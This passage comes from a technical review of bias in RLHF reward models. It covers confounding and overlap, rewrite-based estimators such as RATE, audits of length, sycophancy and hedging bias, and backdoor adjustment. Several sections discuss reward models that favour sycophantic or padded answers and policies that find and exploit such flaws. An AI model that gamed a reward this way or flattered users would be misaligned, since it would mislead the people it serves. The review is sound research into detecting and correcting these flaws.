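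Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore offer a weaker version, latent overlap. They assume that a limited set of features, such as accuracy, tone and length, captures everything about the text that affects the reward. The data then only have to contain the combinations of these features, including features of the prompt, and a reward model can predict the choice for a new pair from old pairs with the same features. For example, a summary should be more concise than a story, so the data need concise and expansive examples of both.

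Even latent overlap can be limited, since work-related prompts seldom get informal responses and complete responses are seldom succinct. The second example resembles the usual problem with length. If nearly every complete response in a dataset is long, the labels contain little evidence about whether annotators wanted completeness or length. In this framework, length bias is mostly a problem of overlap, while confounding refers to the annotators' traits.

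### Adjusting for the whole text removes the overlap

Responses with identical text have the same word count, so adjusting for the full text can't isolate the effect of a cue such as length. Gui and Veitch (2022) explain this problem in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether polite emails get faster replies. Topic and writing quality might affect both politeness and reply time. Adjusting for the entire email would account for them, but it would leave no polite and impolite emails to compare, because emails with the same text have the same tone.

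Their solution is to keep the part of the text that could confound the comparison and throw away the part that only reveals the tone. They train a model to predict each email's reply time if it is polite and if it is rude, and use the two predictions as a summary of the email. They can then check whether polite and rude emails both occur among emails with similar summaries. If not, overlap fails and the researcher knows not to trust the estimate.

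A developer could run a similar check for long and short responses before applying any correction. But the method assumes that the text contains every common cause of the cue and the outcome. An annotator's medical training, for example, is not in the text, though the prompt may hint at it.

### Two experiments with weak overlap

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested the effect of weak overlap on UltraFeedback, a public dataset that gives each response separate scores from 0 to 5 for several qualities. They used two of these scores and computed the preference labels from a formula:

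reward = ¼ · truthfulness + ¾ · instruction following.

Annotators' tastes therefore could not affect the results. The experiment used four training sets of 15,000 pairs each. In one set, the difference in truthfulness between the two responses was unrelated to the difference in how well they followed instructions. In the others, the two differences had correlations of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. The reward models were given only the texts and labels. One test used new pairs with the same correlation as the training set. The other, called out-of-distribution because it breaks the training pattern, used only pairs in which one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better.

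| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, conflicting pairs | Expected share of conflicting pairs in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% | 40% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% | 30% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% | 14% |

The last column comes from a formula they derive for normally distributed scores, ½ − arcsin(ρ)/π, where ρ is the correlation, so it only approximates the real data. It explains the decline, because we can learn how much each feature counts only from conflicting pairs, where each response leads on one feature. When one response leads on both, any positive weights predict the same winner. A training set of 15,000 pairs has about 7,500 conflicting pairs at a correlation of 0 and about 2,200 at 0.9.

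Conflicting pairs are harder even without any correlation, probably because the two leads partly cancel and leave a small difference in reward. The correlation accounts for the fall of 6.7 points down the column, compared with 1.7 points on the ordinary test, so a developer who ran only the ordinary test would hardly notice the effect. The setting is not unusual, since the correlation across all of UltraFeedback is 0.63.

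Their other experiment concerns the annotator's objective. In one part of the hh-rlhf dataset, people judged helpfulness, mostly on requests for assistance, and in another they judged harmlessness, on prompts meant to draw out harmful behavior. The objective is therefore tied to the type of prompt. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used an extended version with synthetic labels for the missing cases, such as which response to a harmful prompt is more helpful. This let them vary how often objective and prompt type matched in 30,000 training examples, from half the time (equivalent to random assignment) to always, as in the original data.

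They compared three reward models, all of which received the objective as well as the text. The base model treats the objective as one more input. The multihead model builds a single representation of the text and passes it to a separate output for each objective. The adversarial model adds a training penalty to this design that discourages the representation from revealing the objective. The table gives accuracy on new examples. In the first three columns of results, the objective and prompt type don't match.

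| Match in training | Base | Multihead | Adversarial | Adversarial, matching cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% | 66.3% |
| 60% | 59.6% | 62.4% | 63.0% | 67.3% |
| 70% | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% | 67.6% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% | 67.9% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% | 68.4% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% | 68.4% |

At a 90% match, only about 3,000 training examples break the pattern, but the adversarial model still learns enough from them to score 3 points higher than the base model. At 100%, that advantage disappears and all three models score just below 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The scores are this low because the training data had no examples of anyone judging a harmful prompt for helpfulness. A hidden confounder can't be the reason, since the models were given the objective. A better model design helps only if the data includes some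 such examples, even if they are rare.

Accuracy on the matching cases rose as the data got worse, so a developer who chose a dataset by ordinary test accuracy would have picked one of the worst for this purpose. The experiment is also easier than practice in one respect, because real datasets seldom record what the annotator was trying to judge.

### When more data cannot help

The proof by Liu and colleagues that preference data can't always reveal a direct effect of the cue rests on a similar gap in the data. Let S be the first response's lead in quality and A its lead in the cue, and suppose that

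P(first response wins) = σ(β_S · S + β_A · A).

The dispute is over whether β_A, the direct effect of the cue, is zero. Now suppose quality and cue are perfectly correlated, so that in every pair A = 2S. If β_S is 3 and β_A is 0, the formula gives σ(3S). If both are 1, it gives σ(S + 2S), which is again σ(3S). The two models assign the same probability to every pair and have the same loss, whether the dataset has ten pairs or ten billion. (The original proof also includes a constant and random error, which don't affect the argument.)

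The models' predictions differ only on pairs that the dataset lacks. Suppose someone pads one of two equally good responses until A = 2 while S stays at 0. The model without a cue effect gives the padded response a 50% chance of winning, and the model with one gives it 88%. Best-of-N selection or further training would soon find such responses. Liu and colleagues deal with this by adding artificial pairs to the training data.

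Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call perfect correlation unrealistic. But the proof understates the difficulty in another way, because it treats quality as already measured. Preference data contain no such measurement, and Liu and colleagues allow S to be any function of the prompt and the responses. A taste for length could therefore be counted as part of quality at any level of correlation. Even data that met all of Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's assumptions would only show what people would choose, so developers need a standard of quality from outside the labels, as they do with sycophancy.

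When cue and quality are strongly but imperfectly correlated, the data can still separate their effects, and more data will help. In a linear regression with two predictors, a correlation of ρ between them multiplies the variance of each estimated effect by 1/(1 − ρ²). At a correlation of 0.9, it takes about five times as much data to get the same precision as with uncorrelated predictors, and at 0.99 about fifty times. Reward models are not linear regressions, so these figures are only rough guides. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe their UltraFeedback result as a statistical problem of this kind rather than a failure of identification. But they kept the training sets at one size, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly more data would close the gap.

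### An early warning from robotics

Researchers studied this problem in robots before it became a prominent concern for chatbots. They called it causal confusion, when a model comes to depend on features that merely accompany the ones that matter. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this reward confusion when it happens during reward learning. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) conducted the first systematic study of it in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons of simulated robot movements, labeled by a program that had access to the true reward. They then trained one robot on the learned reward and another on the true one.

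| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The feeding task shows how such an accurate reward model can fail. In most of the recorded movements, the spoon approached the patient's mouth from the front. In front of the mouth, the spoon's distance to it is the same as the signed difference in position, but the signed difference keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth. The reward model learned to favor a low signed difference, so it gave a higher score for moving the spoon behind the patient's head than for feeding the patient. The dataset had too few movements behind the head to correct this error.

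Deleting irrelevant inputs helped a great deal in the reaching task but not in the feeding task, where the spoon's position was relevant but the reward model used it wrongly. Removing a list of bad cues may therefore not fix a reward model, because a cue such as length can be relevant up to a point and the model may extend the relationship far beyond that point.

More data helped unevenly. Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised the success rate from 5.7% to 60.3% at feeding, but only from 4.0% to 10.0% at reaching and from 0% to 1.3% at scratching. In a simpler running task, where the true reward is almost entirely speed, the larger datasets made the learned reward roughly match the true one. Tien and colleagues also spent 50 rounds collecting new comparisons from the robot's latest behavior and retraining, but the robot still performed poorly. They describe this test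 as preliminary, but it counts against assuming that feedback on a policy's own output will always fill the gaps in the preference data.

Missing information reduced success the most. When the reward model could not observe the food, feeding success fell from 97.3% to 4.0%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time with the same limited view. A reward model for text may have a similar problem when it cannot determine whether a claim is true and has to rely on how confident or thorough the response looks.

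These were small networks with a few dozen numbers as input, and the percentages won't carry over to language models. But the labels in the main experiment came from a program that made no mistakes, so a reward can be badly misdirected even without biased annotators.

### Influences that datasets don't record

Human annotators are less consistent than a program. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The sample is small and doesn't show why people changed their minds. If the changes are random, they add noise that averages out over many labels, but they are more serious if they tend to go in one direction.

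Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that annotators who work for long periods under stress, or with distressing material, come to prefer responses that offer immediate and unconditional emotional validation. Suppose 20% of labels come from annotators in this state, and the state raises the chance of choosing such a response by 15 percentage points. A 50% preference would then become 53% across all labels, which corresponds to a reward lead of about 0.12 under the Bradley-Terry model.

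Hiring more annotators under the same conditions doesn't remove this shift, and it may not make the estimate much more precise. By one calculation, if 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, all 1,000 together provide about as much information as 48 independent annotators.

Whether the annotator's state is a confounder depends on how prompts are assigned. If a contractor sends all the prompts about personal crises to one team, that decision affects both which pairs the team sees and how distressed its members are, so their state confounds the comparison. If the contractor assigns prompts at random, annotators' state is no longer associated with particular prompts. The labels are then free of this confounding but still reflect the preferences of a partly distressed workforce.

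This is still a hypothesis. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labeling, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that they have no direct evidence from people who compare responses. They do say what would count against it, such as label patterns that stay stable over time after accounting for topic, model version and changes to the instructions. Measuring accuracy on held-out labels from the same annotators would not help, because those labels contain the same shift.

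Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue more generally, in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, that people often answer questions on which they have no settled opinion, and that a single label doesn't reveal whether the annotator had one. In an analysis of two datasets, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts, so the inconsistency did not simply average out. The remaining verdicts are not necessarily closer to the truth, because inconsistent annotators may also hold different values, and removing them could then skew the sample.

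### Collecting data that can tell them apart

Randomly assigning prompts to annotators is the most direct way to prevent confounding by the annotator's traits. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and showed each person 20 prompts drawn at random from a set of 60. With random assignment, a doctor is no more likely than anyone else to judge the answers full of jargon. It would also remove the correlation that produces self-agreement. A drawback is that the annotator may not know what the person who asked the question needed.

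If users have to judge answers to their own prompts, developers can record more about the users, such as their expertise and what they were trying to do. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also recommend asking users to explain their choices. The Community Alignment dataset, which Zhang and colleagues built after their survey, has written explanations for 44% of its annotations. These explanations are useful but incomplete evidence, since few people will write that they chose a response because it flattered them.

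Fixing poor overlap requires different responses rather than different annotators. Zhang and colleagues found that the usual method, sampling several responses independently, leaves out much of what people might prefer. A grieving user might want a religious answer rather than a secular one, but annotators can't choose the religious answer if the model never writes it. Across everyday prompts, only 15% of sets of four independently sampled responses included one that reflected traditional values. When the researchers asked a model to write four responses together that represented diverse values, the figure rose to 60%. Data from one model prompted this way was also better for learning preferences about values than ordinary samples from 21 models.

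The same approach should work for length. Developers can ask for short responses that are complete and long ones that are padded, and show both to annotators. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also suggest using pairs that differ in a single feature and prioritizing comparisons the reward model is least certain about. Some combinations will still be rare, because a short response can't cover everything a complicated question requires.

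For unstable judgments, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating some pairs in later sessions, varying the wording of equivalent questions and randomizing the order of responses. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk would also record working time, breaks, earlier assignments and exposure to distressing prompts. All of this can be observed during annotation, but most public datasets lack it, and nobody can reconstruct it afterwards.

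When developers can't collect new data, they can still report a range of possible effects. Frauen and colleagues point to partial identification, which finds all the values of an effect that fit the data, and sensitivity analysis, which quantifies how far a violated assumption could bias the result. In the example with perfectly correlated quality and length, the data show only that β_S + 2β_A = 3. If a developer assumes that neither quality nor length makes annotators like a response less, then β_A lies between 0 and 1.5, and the padded response would win between 50% and 95% of the time. That range is too wide to justify any particular correction for length, but an experiment with a few hundred padded responses could narrow it considerably.

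## Measuring how much a cue changes the reward

Gaps in the preference data matter less when developers are measuring how a cue affects the reward model's score, because they can fill them. If a dataset has no long, empty responses, they can write a few and score them. It is still hard to change the cue without changing anything else about the response.

### The correlation, the effect and the target

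The simplest test for length bias subtracts the average reward of short responses from the average reward of long ones. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) calls this the naive method. It measures a correlation, so the result also includes the effects of any other differences between long and short responses. If the short responses have more typos, and the reward model penalizes typos, length will seem to raise the reward even if the reward model ignores length.

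A better measure is the average treatment effect,

E[R(x, y with the cue) − R(x, y without the cue)],

where R is the reward and the two versions of y match in every other respect. The average can cover all responses, only those that have the cue or only those that lack it, and the results may differ. If the reward rises with length up to 300 words and then levels off, lengthening short responses raises their reward, but cutting 900-word responses to 500 words changes nothing.

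The cue's effect on the reward is also different from its effect on human labels. Suppose padding raises a response's reward by 0.4, which under the Bradley-Terry model predicts that the padded version wins 60% of the time. Measuring the effect on labels requires showing both versions to annotators. If they choose the padded one 60% of the time, the reward model has probably learned their preference. If they choose it 50% of the time, the extra reward has another source, such as a common cause in the training data.

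The bias is the gap between the cue's effect on the reward and the effect developers want. If padding should add nothing to the reward, the bias is 0.4 in both cases. The effect on labels helps explain where the bias came from. The effect developers want isn't always zero. If a numbered list makes the router instructions easier to follow and should add 0.3, a reward model that adds 0.4 has a bias of 0.1.

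### Rewriting each response twice

A language model can write the second version, with instructions to change only the cue, but in practice it changes other things too. Reber and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whatever they asked it to change. Comparing the original with the rewrite therefore mixes the effect of the cue with the effect of the corrections.

RATE, which stands for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator, handles this by rewriting again. For a long response, the language model writes a shorter version and then lengthens that version. The method sets the original aside and compares the two rewrites, since both have had the cleanup. For a short response, the language model lengthens first and shortens second. If Re(y, 1) is a rewrite of y with the cue and Re(y, 0) a rewrite without it, the estimate for a single response is

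R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)) if y has the cue, and

R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)) if y lacks it.

The average of these differences is the estimated effect.

To test the method, Reber and colleagues needed a cue that should have no effect, and chose whether a movie review starts with a vowel. They then added typos only to the reviews that did. Two of their reviews received these rewards:

| Original review | Original | Rewrite | Rewrite of the rewrite |
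|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a vowel, has typos | −7.6 | −5.6 (consonant) | −5.6 (vowel) |
| Starts with a consonant, no typos | −5.2 | −5.2 (vowel) | −5.1 (consonant) |

The naive method compares the two originals and estimates that starting with a vowel lowers the reward by 2.4 points. Comparing each original with its first rewrite gives −2.0 for one review and 0 for the other, an average of −1.0. RATE gives 0 and −0.1, an average of −0.05. Fixing the typos produced the whole 2-point gain in the top row. Across the full experiment, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became more negative as the share of misspelled words grew, while RATE's stayed near zero.

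The cancellation depends on two assumptions. One is that the side changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, so that GPT-4o is as likely to fix a typo when it adds the cue as when it removes it. The other is that the reward is a sum of two parts, one for the side changes and one for everything else. The reward of the version with the cue is then a₁ + s, and the reward of the version without it is a₀ + s′, where s and s′ come from the side changes. Their difference is

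(a₁ − a₀) + (s − s′).

Since s and s′ have the same average, the second bracket averages to zero over many responses, and only the effect of the cue remains. Reber and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased under these assumptions. They present the assumptions as sufficient conditions to show that imperfect rewrites can work, and don't argue that the assumptions always hold.

### What the second rewrite does to length bias

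The direction of the rewrite plausibly makes no difference for typos. This is less plausible for length, because a language model often adds facts when it lengthens an answer and has to drop something when it shortens one. For example, the paper includes a short forum answer that lists the advantages of solid-state drives. A public reward model gave the original answer 0.134, its longer rewrite 0.174, and a shortened version of that rewrite 0.163. The shortened version kept about three quarters of the gain, partly because it kept some of the added explanation.

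The paper lists scores for eight randomly chosen answers from this forum. From these scores, the naive estimate of the effect of length is 0.014, the single-rewrite estimate is 0.019 and the RATE estimate is 0.002. Eight answers are far too few to measure the effect, but they show how much the choice of method can change the estimate.

When added information survives the shortening, both versions contain it and its value cancels, so a RATE estimate for length is closer to the direct effect of length than to the total effect. However, the shortened version may still be longer than the original. The two versions then differ less in length than the original long and short answers did, and this smaller difference accounts for part of the drop in the estimate.

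Across three public reward models, the naive method gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for positive sentiment. Reber and colleagues conclude that length bias may be mainly an artifact of naive evaluation. NCSOFT designed one of the three models to correct several biases in another, including length bias. According to the RATE estimates, that model improved less on length than the naive estimates suggest, and it may have started to penalize complexity.

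That conclusion may not extend to chatbot answers. The length estimates used forum answers and movie reviews, many of them carelessly written, and cleanup matters most for such text. The method also needs a cue that makes sense for every response. When Reber and colleagues asked GPT-4o to give a neutral question about folding clothes a negative sentiment, it described the clothes as "annoyingly the same size".

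### Reward models and people on the same pairs

Later papers use similar rewrites. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) lengthens responses in the style of RATE to test reward models for length bias. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* uses one set of response pairs to measure a cue's effect on both rewards and people's choices. For each of five cues, GPT-4o answered 100 questions, rewrote each answer to magnify the cue, and rewrote it again to remove the cue. Four public reward models scored both rewrites, and three people voted on each pair.

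On average, the reward models gave the magnified version the higher score in over 60% of pairs. Their preference conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs, a figure that the paper calls miscalibration. The results differ greatly by cue:

- **Length:** the reward models favored the longer version 60.1% of the time, and people 33.7%.
- **Lists:** the reward models favored the more structured version 89.5% of the time, about as often as people did, and disagreed with them on only about 15% of pairs.
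- **Jargon:** the figures were 47.5% for the reward models and 20.9% for people.
- **Vagueness:** the reward models favored the vaguer version about 61% of the time and disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs.
- **Sycophancy:** the reward models favored the more agreeable version slightly less often than people, who chose it about half the time. Even so, the two disagreed on 40.6% of pairs.

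Some of this disagreement is noise in the human votes. The paper's agreement score counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds. Three people voting by coin toss would average 0.75, or a little less if some of them declared a tie. The scores were 0.72 for length and 0.74 for sycophancy, so even a perfect reward model would often have conflicted with the majority on those pairs. The votes on vagueness were much more consistent, at 0.86, but three of the researchers cast them because the questions required expertise. But noise pulls preferences toward 50%, so it can't explain why people chose the longer version only a third of the time.

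### Do reward models merely copy annotators?

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* gives evidence against annotators' own biases as a general explanation for those of reward models. Over the controlled pairs, the magnified cues had a mean correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with those of a strong reward model, so people slightly disliked the cues on average while the reward model favored them.

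A reward model can also look more biased than its annotators even when it has learned their preferences exactly. Suppose annotators choose the list in 55% of otherwise equal pairs. A reward model that matches them gives each list a reward 0.2 higher, so it prefers the list in 100% of those pairs. The 89.5% for lists could therefore reflect the annotators' own preferences. In a sample of 2,500 training examples, the structured response won 65.5% of the time when only one response was structured.

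If annotators choose the longer version a third of the time, though, a reward model that copies their preferences should give it a lower score, and the same goes for jargon. The reward models favor both cues, so in these two cases they have learned something other than the preferences of the people in the experiment.

Confounding is a good candidate explanation for the jargon bias. In the training sample, responses with jargon won 54.4% of the time against responses without it, but when a rewrite added jargon to an otherwise similar answer, people chose the version with jargon only 20.9% of the time. One would expect this gap if experts, or stronger models, write answers that are both better and more technical. The reward models chose jargon 47.5% of the time, which is between the two figures.

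Length is harder to explain because its correlation with human choices was about the same in the training sample as in the controlled pairs. Neither the annotators' taste nor a simple correlation in the labels seems to explain the higher scores. The reward models may treat length as a sign of some other feature that annotators preferred.

All of this assumes that the people who judged the controlled pairs had similar preferences to those who labeled the training data. They were different people, and the training data combine several datasets, so the original annotators may have liked jargon or length more than the later judges did. Having the original annotators judge the controlled pairs would test this directly.

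The label may also come from a language model. In the study, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the same pairs and chose the sycophantic version roughly 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. A reward model trained on such judgments could become sycophantic by copying its annotators accurately.

### An audit of five reward models

*One Bias After Another* tests five public reward models against explicit standards for how they should behave. One is from 2023 and is built on DeBERTa, a small language model. The other four are recent, and at the time one of them led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, a standard ranking of reward models.

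The standard for length is that verbosity should not change the reward when correctness is fixed, and in particular should never cause a wrong answer to beat a right one. The researchers took grade-school math problems and collected a wrong answer (184 words on average) and a concise correct answer (171 words) to each. A language model then expanded the correct answers to an average of 477 words. An unbiased reward model would choose the correct answer over the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer was concise or expanded.

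For sycophancy, the researchers added a suggested answer to the user's question. They kept only questions that the reward model got right without the suggestion, so agreement with a wrong suggestion should be 0% and agreement with a correct one 100%.

| Reward model | Concise correct answer beats wrong one | Verbose correct answer beats wrong one | Agrees with wrong suggestion | Agrees with right suggestion |
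|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 30.8% | 89.3% |

**Length.** The older model has the familiar bias toward long answers. It does no better than chance when the answers have similar lengths, but chooses the verbose correct answer 84% of the time. The four recent models have the opposite bias. Their developers curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and the paper suggests they overcorrected. But the audit compares each verbose answer with the original and does no second rewrite, so some of the penalty may be for clumsy rewriting rather than length.

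On the varied prompts of RewardBench 2, the same four models tend to give longer responses higher rewards, with correlations of 0.27 to 0.47 between reward and length. This doesn't contradict the math test, because pooling prompts can produce a correlation even if length has no effect on reward. Some prompts call for longer answers than others, and the training labels don't make rewards comparable across prompts. When the researchers compared 64 candidate responses to the same prompt, the correlation averaged only 0.10 in absolute value across all five models. *Reward Bias Substitution* points out that a reward's measured reliance on a feature depends on the dataset as well as on the reward model.

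**Sycophancy.** The test needs right suggestions as well as wrong ones to separate the effect of the user's opinion from the effect of changing the prompt at all. DeBERTa agreed with wrong suggestions 63% of the time, but it also switched away from its correct answer 40% of the time when the user suggested that answer, so any change to the prompt may change its choices. Skywork-Qwen-8B kept the right answer 96% of the time when the user suggested it, so most of its 24% agreement with wrong suggestions is probably a real effect of the user's opinion.

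**Overconfidence** is easier to isolate, because the researchers only had to put a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" before an answer. They wanted a direct correct answer to score highest, followed by a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer and a direct wrong answer. But hedging the correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. On math questions, Skywork-Llama-8B scored a hedged wrong answer above the same answer stated directly in only 0.7% of cases. It penalized hedging just as consistently on questions it got wrong as on those it got right.

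**Answer order** gives the cleanest experiment because the researchers changed only the position of the correct option in a list. DeBERTa favored the last option, and the other models tended to favor the first. Skywork-Llama-8B's accuracy on math questions differed by 24.3 points depending on whether the correct option came first or last, but there was no difference on another set of questions. Reward models seldom train on multiple-choice questions, so annotators' preferences are an unlikely source of this bias.

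The evidence is weakest for **model style**. For 4,800 responses, the researchers measured how typical each response was of a given language model, compared with nine others, and correlated this with the reward. The average correlations were around 0.1 in size, though some reached 0.2 to 0.4. The paper takes this as evidence that rewards depend on a model's style. But the researchers didn't change the style while holding the content fixed, and a model whose typical responses earn more reward may write better responses.

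The audit measures effects on rewards, not labels, so it shows that biases exist but not where they came from. It also covers only public reward models, since companies rarely release the ones behind their chatbots. For those, the only public evidence is indirect. Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, scored three generations of Google's Gemini models for sycophancy on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is worst. Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 1.43 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview 1.42, but the generation between them scored markedly worse. This is weak evidence that sycophancy persists, because a Gemini model did the scoring and the human raters who checked it were Keough and people he knew. It is even weaker evidence about reward models.

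### Adding and removing a suspected cue

The tests so far require someone to name the cue in advance. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to propose cues by explaining why one of two responses received the higher reward. To test each explanation, a second language model adds the suspected feature to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its reward, and removes it from the higher-scoring response, which should lower its reward. Explanations that pass both tests become training examples of good explanations.

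Plausible explanations often fail at least one of the two tests. When GPT-4o proposed explanations without special training, 35–38% passed both, depending on the reward model. The pass rate was 38–48% for the trained explainers and 19–23% for an older method that chooses from a fixed list of attributes. If every edit moved the reward up or down at random, about 25% would pass.

He and colleagues compare each edited response with its original, so side changes don't cancel as they do in RATE. They get some protection from requiring the reward to rise when a feature is added and fall when it is removed. Suppose every edit also tidies the text, which adds 0.5 to the reward. A feature with no effect then passes when the editor adds it (+0.5) but fails when the editor removes it, because the reward rises again. But the test also rejects real effects that are small. If a feature is worth 0.2, adding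 it changes the reward by 0.2 + 0.5 = +0.7 and removing it changes the reward by −0.2 + 0.5 = +0.3, so it fails on removal. Half the difference between the two changes, (0.7 − 0.3)/2, recovers the 0.2, so the sizes of the changes are more informative than their directions alone.

Some edits change more than the explanation describes. In one example, the prompt asks why cattle can fly, and the proposed feature is answering directly before giving context. The lower-scoring response says confusingly that cattle have wings but can't fly naturally. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start raises its reward by 2.7 points, but this also supplies the clear correct answer that the response lacked. Removing the direct opening from the better response, which still says later that cattle can't fly, lowers its reward by 1.3 points. The smaller figure is probably closer to the effect of directness. Two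 language models rated the quality of such edits above 9 out of 10 on average, but one of them had written the edits.

From 50 pairs scored by the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, He and colleagues identified six suspected biases. Four are padding, polished wording, repeating the user's context and broadening the scope beyond the question. The other two, more assertive wording and adding precise ranges of uncertainty, seem to conflict. A phrase like "80–90% confidence" may earn reward because it sounds expert, whereas "I'm not entirely sure" sounds ignorant.

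The experiment can show that these features raise the reward, but not that they are biases. He and colleagues used a language model to filter out features that seemed relevant to quality, but whether some of the remaining ones are biases is debatable. Repeating the user's context can show that the question was understood, and a range of uncertainty is useful if it is accurate.

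## Adjusting the reward for a known cue

Developers who have identified a cue and measured its effect can try to correct the scores without collecting new preferences. They estimate what each response would score if the cue were the same in every response. This estimate depends on what else they hold fixed, and holding the wrong thing fixed can remove reward that a response deserved.

### The backdoor formula

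Backdoor adjustment estimates the effect of a cue by comparing responses with the same common causes, then averaging over those causes. If u stands for the common causes, the formula is

P(label | do(cue)) = Σ_u P(label | cue, u) · P(u).

Suppose u is the model that wrote the answer. A plain average over long answers weights each model by its share of the long answers. The formula instead weights each model by its share of all answers, so the mix of models is the same for long and short answers.

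The formula is valid if u satisfies the backdoor criterion, which has two conditions in the definition given by Javidian and Valtorta, in *An Overview of The Back-Door and Front-Door Criteria*:

- No variable in u is a descendant of the cue, that is, something the cue affects directly or through other variables.
- The variables in u block every path between the cue and the label that has an arrow into the cue.

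One such path is length ← writer → correctness → label. Comparing answers from the same writer blocks it. The writer also meets the first condition, because the length of an answer can't change who wrote it. If the type of question affects both length and approval, u has to include that too.

Now suppose a strong and a weak model write 500 answers each, and annotators approve or reject each answer without regard to its length.

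| Writer | Long answers | Short answers | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 400 | 100 | 80% |
| Weak model | 100 | 400 | 40% |

Annotators approve (400 × 0.8 + 100 × 0.4) / 500 = 72% of the long answers and (100 × 0.8 + 400 × 0.4) / 500 = 48% of the short ones, so a reward model could lower its loss by rewarding length. But each model wrote half of all the answers, so the formula gives 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 60% for both long and short answers, which removes the 24-point gap.

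Next, suppose annotators do like length, and this taste adds 5 points to the approval rate of long answers and subtracts 5 from that of short ones. They now approve 77% of long answers and 43% of short ones, a gap of 34 points. The adjusted rates are (0.85 + 0.45)/2 = 65% and (0.75 + 0.35)/2 = 55%, a gap of 10 points. Adjustment has removed the 24 points that came from the writers and kept the 10 that come from the annotators' taste. The adjusted gap is the correct causal effect, since lengthening a short answer would raise its approval rate by 10 points. Developers who consider that taste a bias still have to subtract its effect.

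The adjusted gap would also be 10 points if annotators didn't care about length but longer answers contained more useful information. If extra length makes answers more correct, we can't add correctness to u to distinguish the two cases, because correctness is then a descendant of length and the criterion excludes it. Adjusting for it would remove the benefit that length brings through correctness.

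The formula also needs overlap. If the strong model had written only long answers, there would be no data on how often annotators approve its short ones, so one term of the sum would be missing.

### Causal Reward Adjustment

*Causal Reward Adjustment* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2025) applies the backdoor formula inside a process reward model for math. This kind of model scores each step of a solution rather than only the finished answer. A language model proposes several next steps, the reward model scores them, and a search keeps and extends the four best partial solutions.

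The search goes wrong when a bad step gets a high score. In one solution, a step scored 0.973 even though it required x to be both at least 5 and at most −5, which is impossible. Such steps appeared in 49.5% of the cases where the system gave a wrong answer.

Song and colleagues explain this with the graph X ← Z → Y. X is the solution, Y is its score, and Z stands for features unrelated to correctness, such as the length of a step or a stock phrase. They assume that these features shape the solutions and also attract higher labels from human or automated annotators. The correction has three stages:

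1. They train sparse autoencoders on the process reward model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads a solution. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the activations as a combination of many features, only some of which are active at once. The training data contain over 190,000 solution steps.
2. They compare wrong steps that scored high with all other steps, and select the features whose average activation differs most according to a t-test.
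3. For each new step, they set the selected features to a range of values, record the score each time, and average the scores according to how common each value is in the data.

They tested the method with three language models and two process reward models. Average accuracy rose from 57.3% to 60.2% on MATH (competition problems) and from 77.9% to 79.5% on GSM8K (grade-school problems). Every combination improved by at least 0.3 points. Editing the selected features lowered the scores of wrong but high-scoring steps by about 0.04 on average and hardly changed other scores. Editing random features had almost no effect, but this is a weak comparison because most features of a sparse autoencoder are inactive on any given step.

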